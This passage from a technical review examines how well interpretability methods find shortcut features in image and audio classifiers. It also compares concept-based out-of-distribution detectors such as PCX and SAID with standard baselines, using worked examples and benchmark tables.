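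In the same study, retraining PIP-Net with ProtoPDebug did not improve results on either dataset, although ProtoPDebug had helped ProtoPNet in Bontempelli and colleagues' tests. CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift when a language model marked Post-hoc CBM's named concepts, about the same as when people marked them. A concept correctly named "beach" is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a bird's species.

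### SpRAy when few pictures break the pattern

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy can sort the pictures in a dataset by whether they contain a shortcut. Several correction methods need pictures labelled this way, and labelling them by hand is often impractical. They deliberately made the test hard. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 pictures, and very few of those pictures broke the link between the shortcut and the class.

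Each of the five tasks had a shortcut. In Squares, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Two tasks used photographs of celebrities. In one, the classifier had to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was the boldness of a watermark. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases, and the shortcut was each hospital's colour cast. In Follicles, the classifier had to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones, and the shortcut was follicle size.

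The researchers kept the original proportions only for the Follicles dataset and made two versions of each of the others. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class followed the pattern, which left ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, half of the first class had the shortcut feature, but only ten pictures of the second class did.

SpRAy produced usable labels for both classes in five of the nine versions. For these five and a partial success on a sixth, the table shows how well it identified the rare groups, with the published percentages converted into numbers of pictures:

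| Dataset | Rare group | True size | Pictures SpRAy assigned to it | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | First class | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Second class | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Second class | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Metastases | 10 | 11 | 8 |
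| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Metastases | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

SpRAy was nearly perfect on Squares, where the shortcut is simple and easy to see. On the smiling task, it found six of the ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark but put 24 other pictures in the same group. It produced no usable labels for the asymmetric smiling task, for either version of the blond-hair task, or for healthy tissue in the symmetric version of Camelyon17. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, its labels for healthy tissue were about 67% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing.

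The failure on the watermark is surprising, since SpRAy first became known for finding a copyright tag. But every face had a watermark, and only its boldness varied, so the heatmaps did not divide clearly into pictures with and without the shortcut. Delzer and Bender attribute the failure on blond hair to gender being a complex visual feature. Another possible reason is that the model relied less on gender, since its accuracy on the worst group was about 38% in the symmetric version, compared with 2% for the Squares model. SpRAy groups pictures by what the model uses, so a weakly used feature should be harder to find.

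In some of the cases counted as failures, SpRAy may have found a different shortcut. A few images of healthy tissue had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped those images together instead of separating the hospitals. On the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Both features may have been accidental shortcuts, because the black bar appeared only in one class and the background colour seemed to correlate with hair colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and did not investigate further. Finding the black bar might have been useful to someone with no particular shortcut in mind, but the test measures only how often SpRAy finds one particular shortcut.

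In other ways, the results are probably better than an ordinary user would get. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of drawing the maps. An early layer worked better for Squares, while layers near the output were usually better for the other datasets. Clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters. The researchers doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut could reproduce the results.

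Such a user would also have to decide which cluster is suspicious. When 98% of a class follows the pattern, as with the ECG noise that Pahde and colleagues planted, the shortcut is the model's normal behaviour, and the small, odd-looking cluster contains the exceptions.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which needs no group labels, was the best correction method in six of the nine versions, even when the methods that need labels had correct ones. On the symmetric version of Squares, it raised the average accuracy across groups from 51.1% to 94.5%. When the labels came from SpRAy instead, the other methods usually did worse, and one lowered the average on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

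### Naming shortcuts in sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) tested a search that automatically finds and names shortcuts. They trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they selected real recordings to build one training set in which it always occurred with a particular second sound, such as applause with laughter, and one in which it never did.

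The search needs no access to the inside of the classifier and has four steps:

1. Silence different parts of a recording, in pieces of a tenth of a second, to estimate which parts matter most to the answer. Keep the most important tenth and silence the rest.
2. Ask six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, to describe what remains.
3. Have a language model read the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and list five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. Do this separately for each audio-language model.
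4. Keep a concept if it appears for at least three of the six audio-language models.

Bolaños and colleagues tested which of the classifiers trained on biased data had learned the shortcut by comparing each one's recall on recordings with and without the second sound. They averaged two recall rates, one for the target sound and one for all other sounds combined. For liquids, this average fell from 0.847 with female speech to 0.579 without it. It also fell significantly for applause without laughter, birds without wind, and cars without male speech. It hardly changed for dogs without a clock, so that model had apparently not learned the shortcut.

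The search identified three of the four learned shortcuts: "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For birds, it returned only "continuous sound", which a person would have to listen to in order to recognise it as wind. It did not return a clock for the dog classifier, or the second sound for any of the five classifiers trained without that sound.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. The search succeeded in three of four cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. It raised no false alarms in six opportunities, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 46%. The researchers also tried 12 combinations of settings and report the main results for one, which may make the search look somewhat better than it is.

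The count of false alarms covers only the planted sounds. For the normal applause classifier, the list also included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The "explosion" was applause that the audio-language models had mislabeled. The beeps were probably bits of music that the silencing had cut short, since half of the 30 recordings contained music. Crowd noise was in most of the recordings and may have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted. A person checking this classifier would have had to investigate all three.

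Requiring three of the six models to agree filters out some errors, but it can also remove correct answers. One of the six, Audio Flamingo Next, produced the expected concept in all ten cases when Bolaños and colleagues assessed it alone. But they used the same ten cases to identify it as the best model, so it may not do as well on new ones.

### How far the tests are comparable

The studies differ so much in design that no overall success rate would mean anything. The main differences are where the shortcut came from, how much the searcher knew, who did the judging, and whether the study counted false alarms:

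| Study | Origin of the shortcut | What the searcher knew | Who or what judged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, user study | Planted | One group knew that shortcuts were possible | 200 people | Partly, through ratings of normal models |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Planted | The classifier had learned from models with the same shortcut | A trained classifier | Yes |
| Sixt and colleagues | Planted in generated pictures | Participants had a list of five attributes to rate | 240 people | Yes |
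| Enouen and Galhotra | Known shortcuts in benchmarks | Participants knew that they should look for spurious concepts | Six people, assessed by the corrected model's accuracy | No |
| Delzer and Bender | Planted or strengthened, except in Follicles | The researchers knew the shortcut | The researchers, with the true labels | Only for wrongly grouped pictures |
| Bolaños and colleagues | Real pairs of sounds, made more frequent | The search had no information about the shortcut | Language models, checked against the known sound | Only for the planted sounds |

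Prior knowledge probably makes the biggest difference. Almost every searcher in the table had some help, even if it was only a list of attributes that included the right answers. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the participants who received no warning were closest to ordinary users, and they did not reject the faulty models. But they used heatmaps, TCAV or influential training pictures, so their failure is weak evidence about methods that discover concepts. The audio search worked without a hint, but on only four shortcuts.

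None of these studies tested PCX. The evidence that it finds shortcuts comes mainly from its developers, who often knew what to look for because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. A fair test would show people PCX prototypes from a mix of faulty and normal models, without telling them which were which, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only a plain grid of predictions.

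Planted shortcuts are also not a random sample of real ones. A tag or a square is either present or absent, and researchers can choose how often it appears. Follicle size varies continuously, and many follicles are near the boundary between small and large. SpRAy's labels for Follicles were much less accurate than those for Squares, even though the rare groups had over 100 pictures each.

False alarms matter because most of the concepts a search finds are harmless. When Neuhaus and colleagues reviewed ten directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they labeled 322 of the 10,000 as spurious. Suppose those were the only shortcuts, and a new method flagged 90% of them and 10% of the harmless directions. It would flag about 290 shortcuts and 968 harmless directions, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct. A study that reported only the 90% would make the method look far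 more useful than it is.

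## Scoring a new input as familiar or out-of-distribution

Once a class has prototypes, a program can use them to check every new input. It does this in four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and take the class it predicts.
2. Compute the input's concept vector. For PCX, this is the list of concept relevances to the predicted class.
3. Measure how well the vector fits the prototypes of that class.
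4. Compare the resulting score with a threshold chosen earlier on held-out ID data, and flag the input if its score is lower.

The methods differ mainly in what the vector contains and how they measure the fit.

### The two PCX scores

Dreyer and colleagues test two scores. PCX-GMM is the log-density of the concept vector ν under the mixture fitted to the predicted class k:

score = log pᵏ(ν) = log(λ₁p₁(ν) + λ₂p₂(ν) + …)

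PCX-E ignores the weights and covariances. It is the Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, here with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more familiar input:

score = −minᵢ ‖ν − μᵢ‖

Suppose the flamingo model from the earlier example labels a heron in a lake "flamingo", with relevances of 0.10 for red, 0.30 for feather and 0.55 for water. The table compares this input with the two flamingo prototypes, using the same standard deviation of 0.05 for every concept:

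| | A: birds in water | B: heads in close-up |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the prototype | (−0.20, 0, +0.15) | (−0.30, −0.10, +0.50) |
| Euclidean distance | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 16 + 0 + 9 = 25 | 36 + 4 + 100 = 140 |
| Log-density | −6.27 | −63.77 |

The PCX-E score is −0.25, from the distance to A. For PCX-GMM, the log-density under A is 6.23 at the mean and drops to −6.27 at this input, because half of the squared Mahalanobis distance is subtracted. Prototype A's weight of one half lowers this by another 0.69, and prototype B adds practically nothing to the mixture, so the final score is −6.96. The ordinary wading flamingo from the earlier example, with relevances of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.35, scores 4.88.

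Log-densities have no fixed scale. They can be positive or negative, and their highest possible value depends on how many concepts there are and how much they vary. A score of −6.96 is low only compared with the scores of real flamingos.

### The SAID score

Karmacharya and colleagues call their detector SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection, July 2026). It compares SAE features instead of relevances, so its vector does not depend on the predicted class. The class only determines the reference point, which is the mean SAE code of that class's training pictures. If z is the input's code in layer l and μ is the mean code for that layer, the layer's score is their cosine similarity:

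sₗ = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The final score is the plain average over the layers. If four layers give 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 0.65.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so doubling all the activations doesn't change the similarity. It did best overall among the measures Karmacharya and colleagues tried. They suggest that in a sparse code, which features are active may matter more than how strongly they are active.

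### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With 200 held-out flamingo pictures, a developer sorts their scores and puts the threshold just above the tenth lowest. In the example, the threshold can also be calculated. If flamingo relevances followed the mixture, 5% of flamingo pictures would have a squared distance of more than 7.8 from their own prototype, which corresponds to a PCX-GMM score of 1.63 and a Euclidean distance of 0.14. Both scores would therefore flag the heron.

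It is safer to set the threshold by counting held-out pictures, because real relevances may not be Gaussian. The pictures should be held out because a mixture fits its training pictures better than new ones, especially when there are few training pictures, so a threshold based on them would flag too many new flamingos.

This procedure needs no OOD data, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. But it sets only the false-alarm rate, and the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches remains unknown. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that every practical application needs a threshold and lists choosing a good one as an open problem. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests substituting misclassified held-out ID images for OOD inputs when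 choosing the threshold. In its tests, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect classifications was always stricter than the best one for detecting OOD inputs, so this method tends to flag too many inputs.

A developer can set one threshold for all classes or a separate one for each. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a single threshold produces very different false-alarm rates from class to class, so the overall rate changes when the mix of classes changes, even if no OOD inputs appear. They recommend a separate threshold for each predicted class, which kept the false-alarm rate almost constant in their simulations.

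PCX-GMM is probably more exposed to this problem than most detectors, because log-densities are lower for classes that vary more. For example, if a second class has two well-separated prototypes and standard deviations of 0.10 instead of 0.05, its pictures score about 2.1 lower than flamingo pictures that are the same number of standard deviations from their prototype. If both classes are equally common, a single threshold that flags 5% of all ID pictures flags about 1.3% of the flamingos and 8.7% of the other class. If the other class later makes up 90% of the pictures, the overall false-alarm rate rises to 8%. In a layer with 512 filters, doubling every standard deviation would lower the scores by about 355, so one threshold could hardly suit both classes.

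Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough held-out pictures of every class. The bird dataset CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so a 5% threshold would depend on the one or two lowest scores. A compromise would be to subtract each class's average held-out score, then use one threshold for all classes. An average is easier to estimate from 29 pictures than a 5% cutoff, though subtracting it does not correct for classes whose scores are more spread out.

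### The detectors used for comparison

Researchers usually compare new scores with four older ones, none of which uses named concepts or relevances.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest of the probabilities that softmax computes from the class scores, called logits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. It can be misleading as a measure of confidence. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score is still useful because real digits usually got an even higher probability.

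The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits f₁, f₂, … directly:

score = log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

An input's negative energy score is the log of the sum of its exponentiated logits. Unlike a softmax probability, this score depends on the size of the logits. The logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a top probability of 98.7%, but their scores are 10.01 and 5.01. In a real example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, and scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

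PCX loses this information when it normalises the relevances. Energy and PCX therefore measure partly different things, and combining them might work better than either alone.

The Mahalanobis detector is the method most similar to PCX. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) compute the mean activations of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input's score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from its activations to the nearest class mean, even if the network predicted a different class.

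The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each picture's activations to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th closest training picture, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The scaling is essential because ID pictures tend to have longer activation vectors, which can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. In one ImageNet test, scaling reduced the share of OOD pictures that the detector accepted from nearly all to 38%.

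### With or without covariances

Correlations between concepts can greatly change a score. Suppose that red and water have a correlation of −0.8 among flamingos in water, so a picture with more water relevance usually has less red relevance. The heron fits this pattern because it has less red and more water than A, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from A falls from 25 to about 16. An input with the relevances (0.10, 0.30, 0.25) has less of both than A. Its Euclidean distance from A is 0.25, the same as the heron's, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 123.

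On all three datasets that Dreyer and colleagues tested, PCX-GMM did better on average than PCX-E, but PCX-E is safer for classes with few images.

A more basic objection is that the Mahalanobis detector assumes the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on each class and found that the activations did not. The same may be true of relevances.

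Even a correct covariance matrix describes only how ID pictures vary, and OOD inputs may differ from them in other directions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, kept only the directions in activation space that were most useful for detecting a particular OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required examples of the OOD data, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

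### One prototype or many

SAID uses one mean per class and layer. The mixture in PCX-GMM is also a single Gaussian when there is one prototype per class, as in Dreyer and colleagues' OOD tests.

In the flamingo example, the midpoint between the two prototypes would count as the most typical flamingo under a single Gaussian, but under the mixture of two it scores −0.89, below the threshold of 1.63. Cosine similarity to the mean of all flamingo vectors, which SAID uses with SAE codes, would give the midpoint a score of 1 and a real close-up exactly at prototype B only 0.94.

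Using more prototypes makes a detector stricter about inputs that fall between groups, which helps only if real pictures seldom fall there. It can also make prototypes of different classes collide. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counted 55 such collisions, such as between leopard and tiger, in a network trained with six prototypes for each of 100 classes. Collisions matter less for PCX, which compares an input only with the prototypes of its predicted class.

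The nearest-neighbour detector treats every training picture as a prototype, but far fewer may be enough. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet's training pictures, about 13 per class, the FPR95 hardly changed (54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set).

### One layer or several

PCX uses one layer and SAID uses four. In Karmacharya and colleagues' vision transformer, the final layer was best for detecting images from NINCO, which contains new classes, and drawings and other renditions of known classes. Earlier layers were better for detecting textures and corrupted photographs. SAID's AUROC was higher on every dataset with several layers than with the final layer alone.

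Using intermediate layers also improved the nearest-neighbour detector, but sometimes made a variant of the Mahalanobis detector worse. It is therefore uncertain whether PCX would benefit from them, particularly as its prototypes tend to be worse in earlier layers.

The layers also need weights, which Lee and colleagues learn from validation examples so that an uninformative layer gets a weight near zero. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, combining layers raised the share of house-number images detected at the 95% threshold from 54.5% to 91.5%. Karmacharya and colleagues tried weights that rise or fall with depth, weights based on how much the features vary, and taking only the highest or lowest layer score. Some of these worked better for one kind of shift, but a plain average is a reasonable default when you don't know which kind to expect.

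### Storage and computing time

The choice of score has a large effect on how much a detector has to store. The table gives rough figures for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. PCX and Mahalanobis use a layer with 512 filters, and the nearest-neighbour detector uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, as in Sun and colleagues' tests:

| Detector | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Nothing | 0 |
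| PCX-E, one prototype | One mean per class | 0.5 million |
| Mahalanobis | One mean per class and one shared covariance matrix | 0.6 million |
| SAID | Four mean codes per class | 8 million |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the data | About 13 vectors per class | 26 million |
| PCX-GMM, one prototype | One mean and one covariance matrix per class | 132 million |
| PCX-GMM, eight prototypes | Eight means and eight covariance matrices per class | 1.1 billion |
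| Nearest neighbours, all the data | About 1,280 vectors per class | 2.6 billion |

Karmacharya and colleagues present compactness as an advantage of SAID over nearest neighbours. SAID is more compact than the full version of nearest neighbours, but the 1% version stores only about three times as many numbers as SAID and needs no SAEs. SAID also has to store its four SAE encoders, and training them is the most compute-intensive part of the method.

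Scoring is fast. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per picture for softmax and energy, 10 for nearest neighbours with all the data, and 36 for the Mahalanobis detector. PCX also needs a backward pass to compute the relevances, though only from the class score to the chosen layer. Computing separate relevances for every ImageNet class would take 1,000 such passes, which is a practical reason to score only the predicted class.

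### When the predicted class is wrong

PCX and SAID compare an input only with the prototypes of the class that the network predicted, so a misclassified input is compared with the wrong prototypes. If the network mistakes a flamingo for a spoonbill, another pink wading bird, the picture may fit the spoonbill prototypes badly and get a low score. Flagging it would count as a false alarm on an OOD benchmark, because the picture is in-distribution, but a user would want to know that the prediction is doubtful. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting such errors as a separate task. On CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%.

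A network's poor choice of class can also make an OOD input easier to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 that labelled an 8 as a 3, although the 8's activations were closer to those of the 2s. The Mahalanobis detector compares an input with the nearest class. Comparing the 8 with the 3s instead gives a larger distance, so the 8 looks less familiar.

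Errors that produce a normal-looking concept vector are dangerous because PCX can miss them. In the earlier example, a photograph of a dog by the sea activated a water neuron at 8 and a fur neuron at 2, and the score for "dog" was 6. Suppose the score for "ship" is simply the water activation, 8, so the network predicts "ship". The fur activation is the only sign of the mistake, but it does not contribute to the "ship" score. The relevances for "ship" are therefore 1 for water and 0 for fur, exactly as for a ship on the open sea, and PCX would not flag the picture.

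A score based on activations would reflect the fur, though perhaps too weakly to matter. If ordinary ships activate only the water neuron, the dog's cosine similarity to them is still 0.97. Activations also do not help if the network never learned the features that would reveal the mistake. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and the Mahalanobis detector then identified dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so the two animals' activations in the layer before the output largely overlapped.

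## How accurately the scores detect out-of-distribution inputs

When Dreyer and colleagues introduced PCX in 2023, they compared its two scores with softmax, energy and Mahalanobis. They tested networks trained on bird species (CUB), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets and three architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0):

| Training data | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | PCX-E | PCX-GMM |
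|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 92.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |

PCX-GMM was the best detector on birds, and energy was better on the other two datasets. But PCX-GMM's lead over energy on birds comes largely from EfficientNet, where energy averaged 70.8 and did slightly worse than chance (47.7) on LSUN, one of the two datasets of scenes. The gap was smaller on VGG (98.3 for PCX-GMM against 95.4 for energy) and ResNet (98.7 against 96.0). On CIFAR-10, where energy was better overall, PCX-GMM was slightly ahead on VGG (93.4 against 92.7). Choosing a detector from averages is therefore risky without testing it on the network that will use it.

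The OOD datasets were also easy. Most showed scenes, textures or house numbers, which are far-OOD for all three networks. The bird networks also had to reject ImageNet pictures, but Dreyer and colleagues removed the birds from these, so none showed an unfamiliar bird species. For ImageNet they used only the first 50 classes, half of which are fish or birds. Three of the five detectors scored almost 99 or higher there, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

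PCX-GMM scored between 71 and 83 on the outlier test with animals of one family, which is the closest the paper comes to a near-OOD test. PCX might do better with tuning, since the OOD tests used one prototype per class and always the last convolutional layer.

### SAID on ImageNet

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with near-OOD as well as far-OOD pictures. The table compares it with seven other detectors, as averages over eight datasets of new classes. The first number is the AUROC and the second the FPR95, both in percent:

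| Detector | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4 / 26.4 | 89.6 / 30.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.4 / 35.2 | 74.0 / 57.8 |
| ViM | 89.3 / 36.0 | 89.3 / 29.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.0 / 35.8 | 85.6 / 40.3 |
| SHE | 88.9 / 33.9 | 87.5 / 42.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 / 37.1 | 87.2 / 34.1 |
| Maximum logit | 75.3 / 87.6 | 87.2 / 40.3 |
| Energy | 70.8 / 90.5 | 87.1 / 40.0 |

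ViM combines activations with logits. Relative Mahalanobis takes an input's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. SHE compares activations with one stored pattern per class.

SAID has a clear lead on the vision transformer and is about level with ViM on ResNet-50. The averages hide where the lead comes from. In the next table, the datasets form four groups, and the comparison in each group is with whichever other detector did best there:

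| OOD datasets | Transformer: SAID | Transformer: best other | ResNet-50: SAID | ResNet-50: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard and NINCO (near-OOD) | 80.0 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| iNaturalist and OpenImage-O (plants and varied photographs) | 94.7 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits, clothing and chest X-rays | 98.3 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

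Using the best of the other detectors in each group favours them over SAID, but comparing SAID with a single detector throughout gives much the same result. On the four datasets in the first two rows, relative Mahalanobis averages 87.0 on the transformer and SAID averages 87.3. SAID's advantage comes from textures and from greyscale pictures that look nothing like ImageNet, which is useful if a system might receive grossly unsuitable inputs. SAID accepts 3.5% of handwritten digits as in-distribution, and the next best detector accepts 11%.

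SAID is much weaker on SSB-Hard, which contains classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. Its AUROC is 72.6 with the transformer and 64.3 with ResNet-50, and it accepts about 84% of the OOD pictures with both models. Maximum logit, which is the highest class score, reaches 72.5 with ResNet-50 and doesn't need an autoencoder.

SAID also had the best average on covariate shift with both networks, again with a larger margin on the transformer. The tests used artificially corrupted photographs, pictures taken under different lighting and camera settings, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Much of this result comes from the earlier layers. Corrupted photographs largely overlap with ordinary ones in the transformer's last layer, but at layers 4 and 7 they separate and form groups by type of corruption.

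Earlier layers helped the nearest-neighbour detector even more than they helped SAID, but in the main comparison that detector apparently used only the end of the network. Some of SAID's lead may therefore come from using four layers rather than from the sparse autoencoders. A fairer comparison would give every detector the same layers.

It is also debatable whether a detector should flag corrupted photographs at all. Zhang and colleagues count them as in-distribution and found that all current detectors have significant difficulty with tests that include them. SAID's behaviour suits a user who wants warnings about bad image quality, but those warnings are a nuisance if the classifier copes well with blur.

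### How many flags are right

OOD inputs are usually rare in practice, and when they are, most flags are false alarms. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 pictures, 1% of which are OOD, and SAID performs as it did on average with the vision transformer. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so SAID wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID pictures, or 495. It accepts 26.4% of the 100 OOD pictures and flags the other 74 or so. Only about 74 of its 569 flags, or 13%, are correct.

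The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are and how much they resemble the training classes:

| Kind of OOD input | 0.1% of inputs are OOD | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight datasets | 1.5% | 13% | 62% |
| Like NINCO | 1.0% | 9.5% | 54% |
| Like SSB-Hard | 0.3% | 3.2% | 26% |

Catching more OOD pictures would hardly help at this threshold. A detector that caught all 100 would still raise 495 false alarms, and 17% of its flags would be right. For half of SAID's flags to be right while it still catches 74 OOD pictures, it could wrongly flag only about 0.75% of the ID pictures. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD pictures SAID would catch at such a strict threshold, so anyone who plans to use a detector on rare events would need to measure that directly.

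The flags can still be useful. SAID accepts 9,431 of the 10,000 pictures, and only 26 of those are OOD, so the OOD share falls from 1% of all pictures to 0.28% of the accepted ones. Checking 569 pictures by hand to catch 74 OOD ones may be sensible for medical scans but excessive for sorting holiday photographs. Some of the false alarms will be unusual or misclassified ID pictures that a person would want to see anyway.

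### Unfamiliar inputs that contain a shortcut

An OOD input is harder to detect if it contains a feature that the classifier uses as a shortcut. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) call such inputs spurious OOD in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. For example, a photograph of a lake with no birds is spurious OOD for a classifier that recognises waterbirds partly by the water.

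They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and varied how many of the training pictures showed a bird on its usual background. They then tested the energy score on empty backgrounds, and on OOD pictures that had nothing to do with the birds or their habitats, such as house numbers. The table gives the FPR95:

| Training birds on their usual background | Empty land and water scenes | Other OOD pictures |
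|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird", so they were using the background.

In the first row, the detector accepts 60% of the empty scenes even at 50%, where the background is unrelated to the bird and there is no shortcut to learn. Empty scenes are hard to detect partly because every training picture has a similar background. The shortcut raises the acceptance rate by about 14 points, but results varied by about 12 points between runs. Its effect on the other OOD pictures is larger, perhaps because a network that can rely on the background learns less about birds and has fewer features for detecting OOD inputs.

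Ming and colleagues repeated the test with other scores and with a second task. In the second task, networks learned to recognise grey hair in photographs of celebrities, and 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men. The spurious OOD pictures showed bald men, and the network labelled 86.5% of them grey-haired. The table again gives the FPR95, with 70% of the birds on their usual background:

| Score | Birds: empty scenes | Birds: other OOD | Hair: bald men | Hair: other OOD |
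|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram matrices | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

Like Mahalanobis, the Gram score uses activations inside the network, but it checks which activations occur together. Both scores nearly solve the ordinary OOD test but still accept most of the spurious inputs. In a simpler task with coloured digits, however, the Gram score accepted only 4.3% of the spurious inputs, so it can sometimes detect them.

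Nobody seems to have run this test on PCX or SAID, but an invented example suggests when PCX would fail. Suppose a network's "waterbird" score usually gets 60% of its relevance from water and 40% from the bird, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In an image of an empty lake, all of the relevance comes from water, which is four standard deviations from normal, so PCX would flag it. Now suppose the network usually gets 95% of the relevance from water, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The empty lake is then only one standard deviation from normal, so PCX would not flag it. PCX would therefore miss the inputs on which the classifier is most wrong, because the shortcut alone looks normal when the classifier depends almost entirely on it.

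It therefore makes sense to look for shortcuts before relying on a detector. Once a shortcut is found, a good test is whether the detector flags photographs that show the shortcut without the object, like those in Neuhaus and colleagues' Spurious ImageNet.

### Test sets that contain known objects

A detector's score also depends on whether the "OOD" pictures in a benchmark really are OOD. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 400 random pictures from each of a dozen datasets that researchers use with ImageNet. Such objects appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 41.6% from SSB-Hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist.

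Some of these errors affect whole classes. SSB-Hard and its easier companion contain classes such as "rainbow lorikeet", although ImageNet already has "lorikeet". Other errors are incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. These errors tend to penalise better models. In one image of a desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and got credit for detecting an OOD input.

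To estimate how much this matters for SAID, we can consider a perfect detector that gives every truly OOD picture a lower score than any ID picture, and treats pictures with hidden ImageNet objects like other ID pictures. On SSB-Hard, it would rank 58.4% of the supposed OOD pictures correctly every time and the other 41.6% correctly half the time, so its AUROC would be 58.4 + 20.8, or about 79. SAID's 72.6 looks much better compared with 79 than with 100.

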